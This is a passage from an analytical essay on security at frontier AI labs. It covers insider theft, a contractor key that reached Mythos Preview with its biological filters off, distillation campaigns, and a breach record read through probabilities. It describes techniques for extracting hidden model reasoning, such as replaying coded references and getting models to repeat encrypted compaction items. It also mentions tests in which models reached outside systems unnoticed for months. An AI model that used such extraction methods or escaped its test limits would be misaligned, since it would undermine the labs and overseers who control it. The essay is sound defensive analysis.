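The espionage counts failed because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The case is therefore weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence than the original verdict suggested. It is much better evidence about ordinary insiders, because the theft went on for almost a year even though the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial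 Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

A harder boundary against outsiders would have made no difference, because Ding already had an account and a laptop inside. Vetting when Google hired him would probably have missed the problem too, since the offer from China came later. Internal controls were more likely to work. RAND's third security level includes software that detects sensitive data leaving the network and unusual behaviour by employees. Such software can miss text copied into a new document, which is why the fourth level adds tracking of copies. Need-to-know access could also have reduced what he could collect. With these measures, Ding might still have left with a good understanding of Google's systems, but probably without 2,000 pages of detail.

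### When the thief joins a rival or runs the office

Stolen know-how can also go to a domestic competitor. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These are allegations in a civil case, so they are weaker evidence than Ding's surviving convictions. If they are accurate, blocking copies to personal storage might have protected the files, but no control could have removed what the engineer had learned in the normal course of his job.

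Departing employees differ from spies because they can often join a competitor legally and may reveal secrets unintentionally. California, where many frontier labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Labs can ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realise that something they know is a protected secret. A researcher who tells a new employer "we tried that and it didn't work" may save it months of experiments without handing over any documents.

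Senior employees can also steal what a perimeter is meant to protect. Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, sold his employer's components for breaking into computers to a Russian broker. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Need-to-know rules tend to give managers more access than their staff, so a rule that nobody, however senior, can remove such material alone would be more promising here.

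### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

The incident at Anthropic in spring 2026 involved access to models, not knowledge of how to build them. Anthropic pays outside companies whose workers test and grade its models' answers. A few of these workers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives this account in covering a risk report Anthropic published in August.

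The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was exposed without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no model weights or customer data and did not break into the company's core networks.

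Press reports from April about a group that gained access to Mythos Preview on its launch day probably describe the same incident. The group met in a private online forum and used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its members guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune (2026). If the two accounts match, a leak at one supplier helped people misuse their access through another.

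A stronger boundary around the weights would not have prevented this, and the existing one appears to have worked. The inner controls failed. If each key had worked only for one person and one assigned task, the contractors would have had much more trouble reaching Mythos Preview. Better monitoring might have caught them sooner. The 90-minute response was impressive, but it began only when somebody told Anthropic, after the access had been open for weeks.

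According to the same risk report, Anthropic's insiders included about 50,000 people who used its feedback platforms without the biological filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. The company later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, a lab that vets a few hundred researchers itself but leaves the vetting of 50,000 contractors to its suppliers has a strict perimeter only for the researchers.

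### How much do insider controls and chip shortages help?

Supporters of a hardened perimeter can reply that their plans already account for insiders. RAND's 2024 study called for an insider-threat programme at SL3, and the draft SL5 standard includes vetting, monitoring and two-person controls. On this view, Fuchs and Ding show what happens when an organisation keeps outsiders out but lacks the insider controls that a full perimeter includes.

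This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a perimeter means only firewalls and guards, but it is easy to stretch too far. If "perimeter" covers every measure that might have stopped a leak, then no leak can count as evidence against perimeters. It is more useful to ask what insider controls can prevent.

These controls work best on things that have to leave as files. An insider can't memorise a trillion numbers, so anyone who wants the weights must get them past the egress limit or persuade someone else to help. The two-person rule is valuable here because it prevents an administrator from switching the limit off alone. The same controls also work reasonably well on large collections of code and documents, such as Ding's. They do least to protect ideas that someone can describe in conversation, because nobody can require a second person's approval before an employee speaks. Strict travel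 and contact rules would reduce the opportunities, but many researchers might refuse to accept them.

The other reply is that a thief still needs chips, data and engineers to turn a leaked insight into a finished model. The need to produce plutonium similarly delayed the Soviet bomb programme.

How reassuring this is depends on who has the insight. A small terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, whatever it knows. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some methods for improving a model after training are cheap, so a small team could apply them to a model that is free to download. A thief without chips could also sell the secret to someone who has them.

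A rival American lab already has the computing power, so the reply fails almost completely there. China lies somewhere in between. Research cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives some support to Aschenbrenner's estimate that a year's leaked insights could cancel the advantage from export controls. It also puts the yearly gain from better algorithms at roughly threefold.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why know-how and computing power are hard to separate. Its models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of better methods. But the company still needed a great many chips. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, far above the $5.6 million it reported for one final training run.

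Secrets also lose their value as other researchers make the same discoveries. If a rival would find a method on its own after 12 months and it leaks after eight, the lab has still kept two-thirds of its potential advantage. So compartments and exit procedures can be worthwhile even if the secret is certain to get out eventually. But they are a poor basis for Aschenbrenner's hope of keeping a lead of a year or more, because a lab would have to protect many small ideas, each known to people who may be working for a competitor next year.

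## Does capability leave through the product anyway?

A lab could put its weights behind a strict egress limit, restrict its best ideas to thirty people, and still sell answers to millions of strangers every day. A rival can train its own model on those answers, or catch up within months through its own research. Either way, securing the weights would protect less than their training cost suggests.

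### How distillation works

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee, explained distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can train a different one. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. A company that wanted its model to get better at repairing software might proceed like this:

1. It collects thousands of broken programs and asks the teacher to repair each one.
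2. It saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
3. It runs the repaired programs and discards those that still fail.
4. It adjusts the student's weights so that, given the same problem, the student assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer.
5. It tests the student, finds the tasks it still fails, and asks the teacher for more examples of those.

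In step 4, training lowers the sum of −log p over the tokens in the answer, where p is the probability the student assigned to each token. A token with a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with 90 per cent adds 0.11. After enough varied examples, the student can often repair programs that the teacher never processed.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists other uses for a teacher model, which can invent training problems, remove errors from existing data and grade the student's attempts. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has correctly rewritten a large piece of software in another programming language.

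Distillers especially want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. These include the approaches the model tried and abandoned, so they are better training data than final answers alone. Many American developers therefore hide the traces or show customers only a summary.

Distillation doesn't require breaking into a lab, because the student model learns only from answers the lab sends out. Developers routinely distil their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for doing so. Toner told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated distillation by Chinese competitors as a breach of their terms of service. The large campaigns also involved fraud, such as paying with stolen cards, but the fraud only gets a distiller past the sign-up checks.

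### What the agencies and the labs observed

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, often through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide who is using the models.

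The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it helped them. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

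The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and that it released R1 in early 2025. This cannot be right as written, because their list of the American models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Anthropic could observe the requests more directly because they came to its own servers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs, including five of the six named by the agencies, and gives totals for five of the seven. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

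| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

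Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak it sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about one request per account every 100 seconds. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

Moonshot and DeepSeek used a less direct method. Claude returns its hidden reasoning as a coded reference, which later requests can use to retrieve it. The two companies saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new conversations.

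Anthropic could count and read these requests, but it had to infer who sent them and what happened to the answers. It attributed the campaigns with "high confidence". It also states, without giving its evidence, that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of its Qwen models. In at least one case it could see more of what happened next, because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor the training runs.

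OpenAI detected a distillation campaign that began in early July. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, the company said the operators had manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI blamed parts of the campaign on people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

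In October the security company Xint showed how someone could extract such reasoning from OpenAI's service. The service can use a model to compress a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer cannot read. Xint had the model GPT-5.6 Sol reason about a problem, compressed the result, and gave the encrypted item to two older OpenAI models with an instruction to repeat their input word for word. It recovered the reasoning from their replies. Mascellino (2026) reported in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, but it did not report training a model on the extracted reasoning.

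These findings made a legal argument from August out of date. LawAI, a research institute, had written that distillers got only the kind of output available to any legitimate user. It said the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but at the time it saw no evidence that they could.

OpenAI has since tightened its defences. In an internal OpenAI test reported by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. But distillers can try many times. Anthropic saw one lab send more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then use the successful ones in a larger campaign. At a 0.2 per cent success rate, 12,000 attempts would still yield about 24 successes.

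O'Shei objects that honest customers pay for this reasoning and need to see it, because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

### How much does the student gain?

CNAS argues that distillation must work, since capable companies in a competitive market would not put so much effort into it otherwise. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

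CNAS also relies on the volume of text. Anthropic reported in February that three Chinese companies made 16 million exchanges with Claude. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek reportedly used to fine-tune R1. A third would be about 8 to 21 times as much, which is a large difference but only about one order of magnitude.

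If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as those, they would total between 1.4 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The lower figure is nearly six terabytes of plain text. Even if half of that was Alibaba's own prompts, the data that left through the public interface would still be larger than the two-terabyte weights file in the earlier examples. An egress limit low enough to prevent this would also block most customers.

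An American model's contribution to another developer's finished model is hard to isolate. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes how a developer might use an American model only to make a first batch of data for a small specialised model, which then helps with a later stage of the work.

The labs have run smaller experiments. Anthropic found that distillation could significantly improve coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. OpenAI found that student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. Both companies want governments to act against distillers, so independent replication would be valuable. For now,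 the evidence supports the claim that distillation helps, but not the agencies' stronger claim that Chinese labs mainly depend on it.

### How closely do open models follow?

Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run those models, and other developers can distil from them without dealing with an American lab. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely increasingly on open-weight teachers because the best ones are now so strong.

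The experts cited in The Cipher Brief put China seven to ten months behind the United States. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers thought China's embrace of open-weight models was closing the gap. But the gap depends on the task. CNAS noted in June that Chinese models came closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This might be because distillation transfers coding ability more easily, or because Chinese companies chose to concentrate on coding. Comparisons of public models also understate the lead of any lab holding back a stronger one.

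In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security company AISLE then reported that freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, some of them decades old.

The models AISLE tested had an easier task, however. AISLE's researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and gave the models only those pieces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). Anthropic appears to have pointed Mythos at whole codebases.

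Suppose someone splits a large program into 10,000 pieces, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound pieces will raise about 500 false alarms, which somebody has to check to find the real flaw. If better tools cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, there will be only about ten false alarms. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan, thought smaller models might achieve comparable results with careful prompting, better tools and more skill. On this evidence, open models had made part of Mythos's ability available to experts but had not made it easy for everyone else to use.

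Nolan also quotes a security executive who said that people at Anthropic expected such abilities to be broadly available in six to 18 months. Counted from April, that is between October 2026 and October 2027.

### What outputs do not give a rival

Supporters of a perimeter can reply that a model's answers are a poor substitute for its weights, because a distiller needs a working teacher model and the copy may be worse. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a White House memo in which the science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones. That wording allows for weaknesses that a benchmark would miss.

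Moonshot's behaviour gives this reply some support. Over ten days it secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as the work of its own model. Moonshot would have had less reason to do this if its model had been just as good, though it may also have been short of chips.

A lab can also cut distillers off, but usually only for a while. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. If customers reach the model through a cloud company that promises to keep their requests private, the developer may not see those requests. The agencies recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them, but an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would then get worse answers and no explanation.

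Stronger safeguards sometimes prevent extraction. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's model because their safeguards were weaker. A lab's protection therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5, so that model's safeguards did not stop everyone.

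Supporters have their strongest case with unreleased models, because a distiller cannot learn from answers it never receives. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. Restricted access can also fail, as it did when contractors reached Mythos Preview in the spring, but access by a few people with a borrowed key is a much smaller leak than 151 million exchanges.

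| | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Examples of the skills it asked about | The whole model |
| Work still to do | Train a student, which takes chips and engineers | Find enough chips to run the copy |
| Quality | Uncertain, and probably below the original | The same as the original, unless compression damaged the file |
| Original safeguards | Do not carry over to the student | Present at first, but the thief can remove them |
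| Models not yet released | Out of reach without special access | Exposed as soon as they exist |
| What the lab can do once it notices | Ban accounts and limit further losses | Nothing to recover the copy |

Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier. The thief could ask unlimited questions, read the full reasoning and see the probability of every possible next token, without an account the lab could close. The weights are therefore still worth guarding, even though distillation works without them. But because it works, a perimeter protects a model most before the public release, and less with each month that distillers and competitors have to catch up.

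### Planning for the spread

If many people will have similar abilities within a year or two, governments and companies have to prepare for that, however well one lab guards its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broad case for preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

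For a model like Mythos, resilience mostly means fixing software before attackers can exploit it and limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't use it, whether their model was stolen, distilled or trained independently by a rival, while a perimeter only helps against theft.

But if organisations change slowly, they may not be ready when the capability spreads. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that many people believed came from the NSA. Attackers later used some of the leaked code in WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Better secrecy at the NSA or faster patching by the victims would have reduced the damage.

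### How much time must a perimeter buy?

A perimeter cannot keep an ability scarce for longer than rivals need to develop it themselves. If open models catch up after eight months, and a thief would otherwise take the weights after one, perfect security extends the lab's lead by seven months. Any delay that the security causes reduces that gain. If it slows the lab by 10 per cent, the lab loses a little over a month of progress each year.

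The remaining delay has to be long enough to do something useful. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. With another month for customers to install the fix, a perimeter around a Mythos-like model would need to hold for about four months. The extra safety work that Aschenbrenner wants would take six months. A perimeter that delays a thief by only two or three weeks would achieve little for either patching or safety work.

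These periods are much shorter than the two years that came up in the argument over state-proof security. If the risk of theft is the same every month, the chances over shorter periods are:

| Chance of holding for two years | For four months | For eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 93% |
| 50% | 89% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% | 46% |

Even a perimeter with a 10 per cent chance of holding for two years would probably last long enough for the most important repairs. A real thief might concentrate on the first few months, when the model is worth most, so the true chances could be lower. The lab would also need the perimeter in place before training ended, because any later delay would shorten the four months.

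This works for software because a developer can patch millions of machines in a day. Defences against an engineered disease, such as new vaccines or better ventilation, can take years to put in place. If open models trail the frontier by less than a year, no perimeter around one lab's weights can provide that much time, so preparation has to begin before the dangerous model exists.

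## What the record of breaches at AI companies shows

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect themselves, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought their security was well below what they needed against China. The article also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thought the labs' spending on security didn't match how they talk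 about risk and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair, but the rating could be either too low or too high as a result. An outside reviewer can't give credit for a good control unknown outside the company, or find a forgotten copy of the weights.

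The public evidence for the rating is also limited. Several outlets repeated it within a day, but all relied on the Financial Times and its two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Neuberger has some connection to the rating scale, since RAND thanked her for contributing to the 2024 study behind it.

The Washington Times (2024) covered similar warnings from the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found weak security at the labs. Edouard Harris, one of the firm's founders, said security was "far lower" at labs that did not belong to a giant such as Google or Microsoft. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) described a study that had circulated in the White House. All of these are judgements about what an attacker could do, and they don't establish that anyone has done it.

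The rating also covers only part of what the labs must now protect. In the same week, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. An egress limit would not protect a discovery that fits on a few pages.

### What Anthropic does not promise to stop

Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 makes the rating look plausible. In an appendix on weight security, Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new chains of zero-days. It adds that no frontier developer can yet defend against these attackers. A security blog's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out these limits.

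In its February risk report, Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require skill, so it includes any engineer with that access.

Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, is different from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop insiders with real access, many of whom ASL-3 leaves out. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, and the reviewers put Anthropic in roughly that position. The February report also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state.

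Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data and a second person's approval for access to the weights. Both would hinder an insider or a spy, even where such attackers are out of scope. Staff devices run only approved software. The most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations even if the password is right.

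Outsiders can't easily judge how well these controls work. In the August report, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. In February it had marked a redaction on only one, the rule requiring a second person's approval. The change might mean that Anthropic had found more weaknesses, or only that it had become more careful about describing them.

Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons:

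- It is adding computing power from several providers, and some of them have less mature security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers.
- As it closes other ways to copy its models' abilities, such as distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

A rival that can cheaply train on a model's answers has less need to break in and steal its weights. If Anthropic succeeds in stopping this practice, known as distillation, it should expect more serious attempts on the weights, so a past with few incidents is a poor guide to the next few years.

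The stakes have also risen. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model called "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable commentary, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the model's theft would be extremely bad and criticised Anthropic for still protecting it only to ASL-3.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. But it also considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams, or greatly speed it up, as soon as early 2027. If so, the main hardening work might finish several months after the arrival of the model that most needs protection.

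In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It also warned that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

### What has got out so far

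The table lists some of the best-known intrusions and accidental leaks at AI companies.

| When | Company | What got out | Were weights involved? | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of AI designs from a staff discussion forum | No | The New York Times reported it in July 2024 |
| March 2023 | Meta | The first Llama models | Yes | Someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan |
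| November 2023 to early 2024 | Microsoft | Emails of senior leaders and security staff, then some source code | None reported | Microsoft disclosed it |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes | Someone posted it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Chat histories and secret keys, in an open database | None reported | The security company Wiz found it |
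| March to April 2025 | xAI | A key to unreleased models, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub | No, only access | Outside researchers found it |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, through its supplier Mixpanel | Names and email addresses of some business customers | No | OpenAI disclosed it |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Draft documents about Mythos, and source code for its coding tool | No | Outsiders noticed the files online |

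In the two leaks of weights, the company had already sent copies outside its own perimeter, so a stronger boundary around its servers would have made no difference. Meta had offered its models to approved researchers, and a download link appeared about a week after the announcement. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. These leaks support the case for keeping few copies, but they are weak evidence on whether a lab can keep a spy away from a model it never shares.

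The intruder at OpenAI got into the company's internal messaging but not the systems where it built its models. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The attack on Microsoft is the clearest case of a state getting into a major AI company. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into one on an old test system that did not require a second proof of identity. From there they reached senior leaders' email, and Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice.

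In January 2024 Microsoft said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. In March it said they had accessed some of its source code. The first statement may have been honest, but a company's early account of an intrusion describes only what it has found so far.

The attack is also evidence that a state doesn't always need advanced skills to break in. The Russian agency behind it got in by guessing a password, though such an agency can obtain zero-days. Closing every old test account might not keep the agency out, because it would then have reason to use its better tools.

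The xAI leak came closest to a frontier model. An employee accidentally published a working key, which stayed valid for almost two months after researchers first warned the employee. Anyone who found the key could have queried unreleased models, as contractors later did with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but could not have copied the weights.

Companies also invite some break-ins. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that people used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. The defender can fix a flaw found this way, but attackers can use the same models without reporting what they find.

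The public record contains many leaks of emails, code, keys and ideas, but leaks of weights only where the developer had already shared them. This may be because labs guard their weights better than everything else and the files are hard to move, or because anyone who steals closed weights has good reason to keep quiet. We can't tell which from the record, because it includes only the cases that somebody revealed.

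### What silence is worth

The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The less likely a theft would have been to become public, the less reassuring this finding is.

Suppose someone believes there is a 30 per cent chance that a thief has copied a closed frontier model, and that such a theft would become public 20 per cent of the time. If there was no theft, there is nothing to report. The chance of a theft, given silence, is then:

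(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 0.26

The silence lowers the estimate by only four percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Chance of theft before considering the silence | If 20% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

If a breach is unlikely to become public, a lack of reports only slightly changes people's estimates of whether one happened. Two people who see the same lack of reports can still disagree by almost 50 percentage points.

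The 20 per cent chance used above for a theft becoming public may be reasonable, because somebody has to notice the theft and then somebody has to reveal it. A 40 per cent chance of noticing and a 50 per cent chance of disclosure after that would give 20 per cent. Even if each step had a 60 per cent chance, the chance of both would be only 36 per cent.

Recent experience at Anthropic suggests that labs can take months to notice that their models have reached outside systems. A follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses tests in which this happened. The earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter criticizes Anthropic, but these dates come from the company's own reply.

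The contractors' use of Anthropic's models without biological filters also shows how a lack of alarms can mislead. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so anyone checking that record would have found nothing even if there had been something to catch.

The problem may be smaller for weights than these incidents suggest. A transfer of several terabytes is much easier to see than a bad conversation, and Anthropic's egress limits are designed to make it stand out. But a spy will try to stay hidden, which most of the contractors had no reason to do.

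AI companies have a mixed record on disclosure. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems quiet for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it. Anthropic has published embarrassing failures that it could have kept private. A theft of model weights would be harder to disclose, because the news could frighten customers and investors, and a government might ask for secrecy while it investigated.

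Thefts can also take time to become public. If half of those that eventually come out take more than a year to do so, a theft in the past year would have had only a 10 per cent chance of being public by now. The absence of public reports would then lower a 30 per cent estimate of the chance that a theft had occurred to 28 per cent. The absence of reports up to December 2025 is therefore better evidence about whether the models of 2023 were stolen than about those of 2025.

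### Silence about whom?

The chance that a theft becomes public varies too much between thieves for a single figure to be informative. A gang might demand a ransom or sell copies, and an activist might post the weights online, as someone did with Llama's, but an intelligence service would gain most by keeping the theft secret.

Suppose the 30 per cent consists of a 10 per cent chance of theft by a gang or activist and a 20 per cent chance of theft by a state, and that at most one of these happened. Suppose also that 80 per cent of thefts by gangs or activists would become public, and 10 per cent of thefts by states. If no theft has become public, the chance of theft by a gang or activist falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. The chance of theft by a state stays at 20 per cent, because ruling out most thefts by gangs or activists makes the remaining possibilities more likely, which offsets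 the small reduction from the lack of news.

This roughly matches the December rating. If the labs are near SL3, they should be able to stop most gangs, and the absence of reports suggests that gangs have failed or not tried. Neither the rating nor the absence of reports is much reassurance about state attackers.

The absence of a theft also doesn't necessarily mean that a defence succeeded. Suppose the 30 per cent came from a 40 per cent chance that a capable attacker had made a serious attempt and a 75 per cent chance that such an attempt would work. Suppose also that failed attempts stay secret.

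| What happened | Before considering the silence | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made a serious attempt | 60% | 64% |
| An attempt failed | 10% | 11% |
| An attempt worked and stayed secret | 24% | 26% |
| An attempt worked and became public | 6% | 0% |

On these numbers, the most likely reason no breach has been reported is that nobody has seriously attempted one. The lack of reports raises the chance that the defences would hold against a serious attempt only from 25 to 29 per cent. A lab that cites its clean record as proof of good security is therefore claiming too much, even if it has never been breached.

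The labs seem to believe that states are trying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that sells threat intelligence, said that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. His business benefits from that view, and attempts to recruit staff or steal documents are not necessarily attempts to steal the weights. If serious attempts are common, the first row of the table should shrink and the two below it should grow.

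### Looking at what a thief would do

Companies' behaviour may be better evidence of whether a model has been stolen than public announcements are. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation went to great trouble to collect its models' answers in 2026, and Moonshot even passed its own customers' requests to Claude. A company with a stolen copy of Claude and enough chips to run it would have had much less reason to do either.

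If such behaviour is half as likely when a thief has the weights as when nobody does, then that behaviour and the silence together would lower the original 30 per cent to about 15 per cent, a much larger drop than from the silence alone. The factor of a half is a guess and might be too strong. An intelligence service could keep stolen weights from private companies to protect its source, or the stolen model could be an old one. A rival with a copy might also keep distilling because stopping suddenly would look suspicious.

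Good Chinese models are only weak evidence that Chinese labs have stolen American weights, because labs with capable researchers of their own could also produce them. Toner told the Senate that American AI companies are vulnerable to intrusions and insiders, but also that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative and that several factors matter at least as much as distillation.

### How each side reads the record

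People who want a hardened perimeter can explain the lack of reported weight thefts in two ways that fit their case. If a state has already stolen some weights without anyone noticing, labs need better detection and stronger defenses for the next model. If nobody has made a serious attempt, labs still have time to build those defenses before someone does. Rosen, who said that experts had been warning about this "for years", sees the ratings as a reason to hurry.

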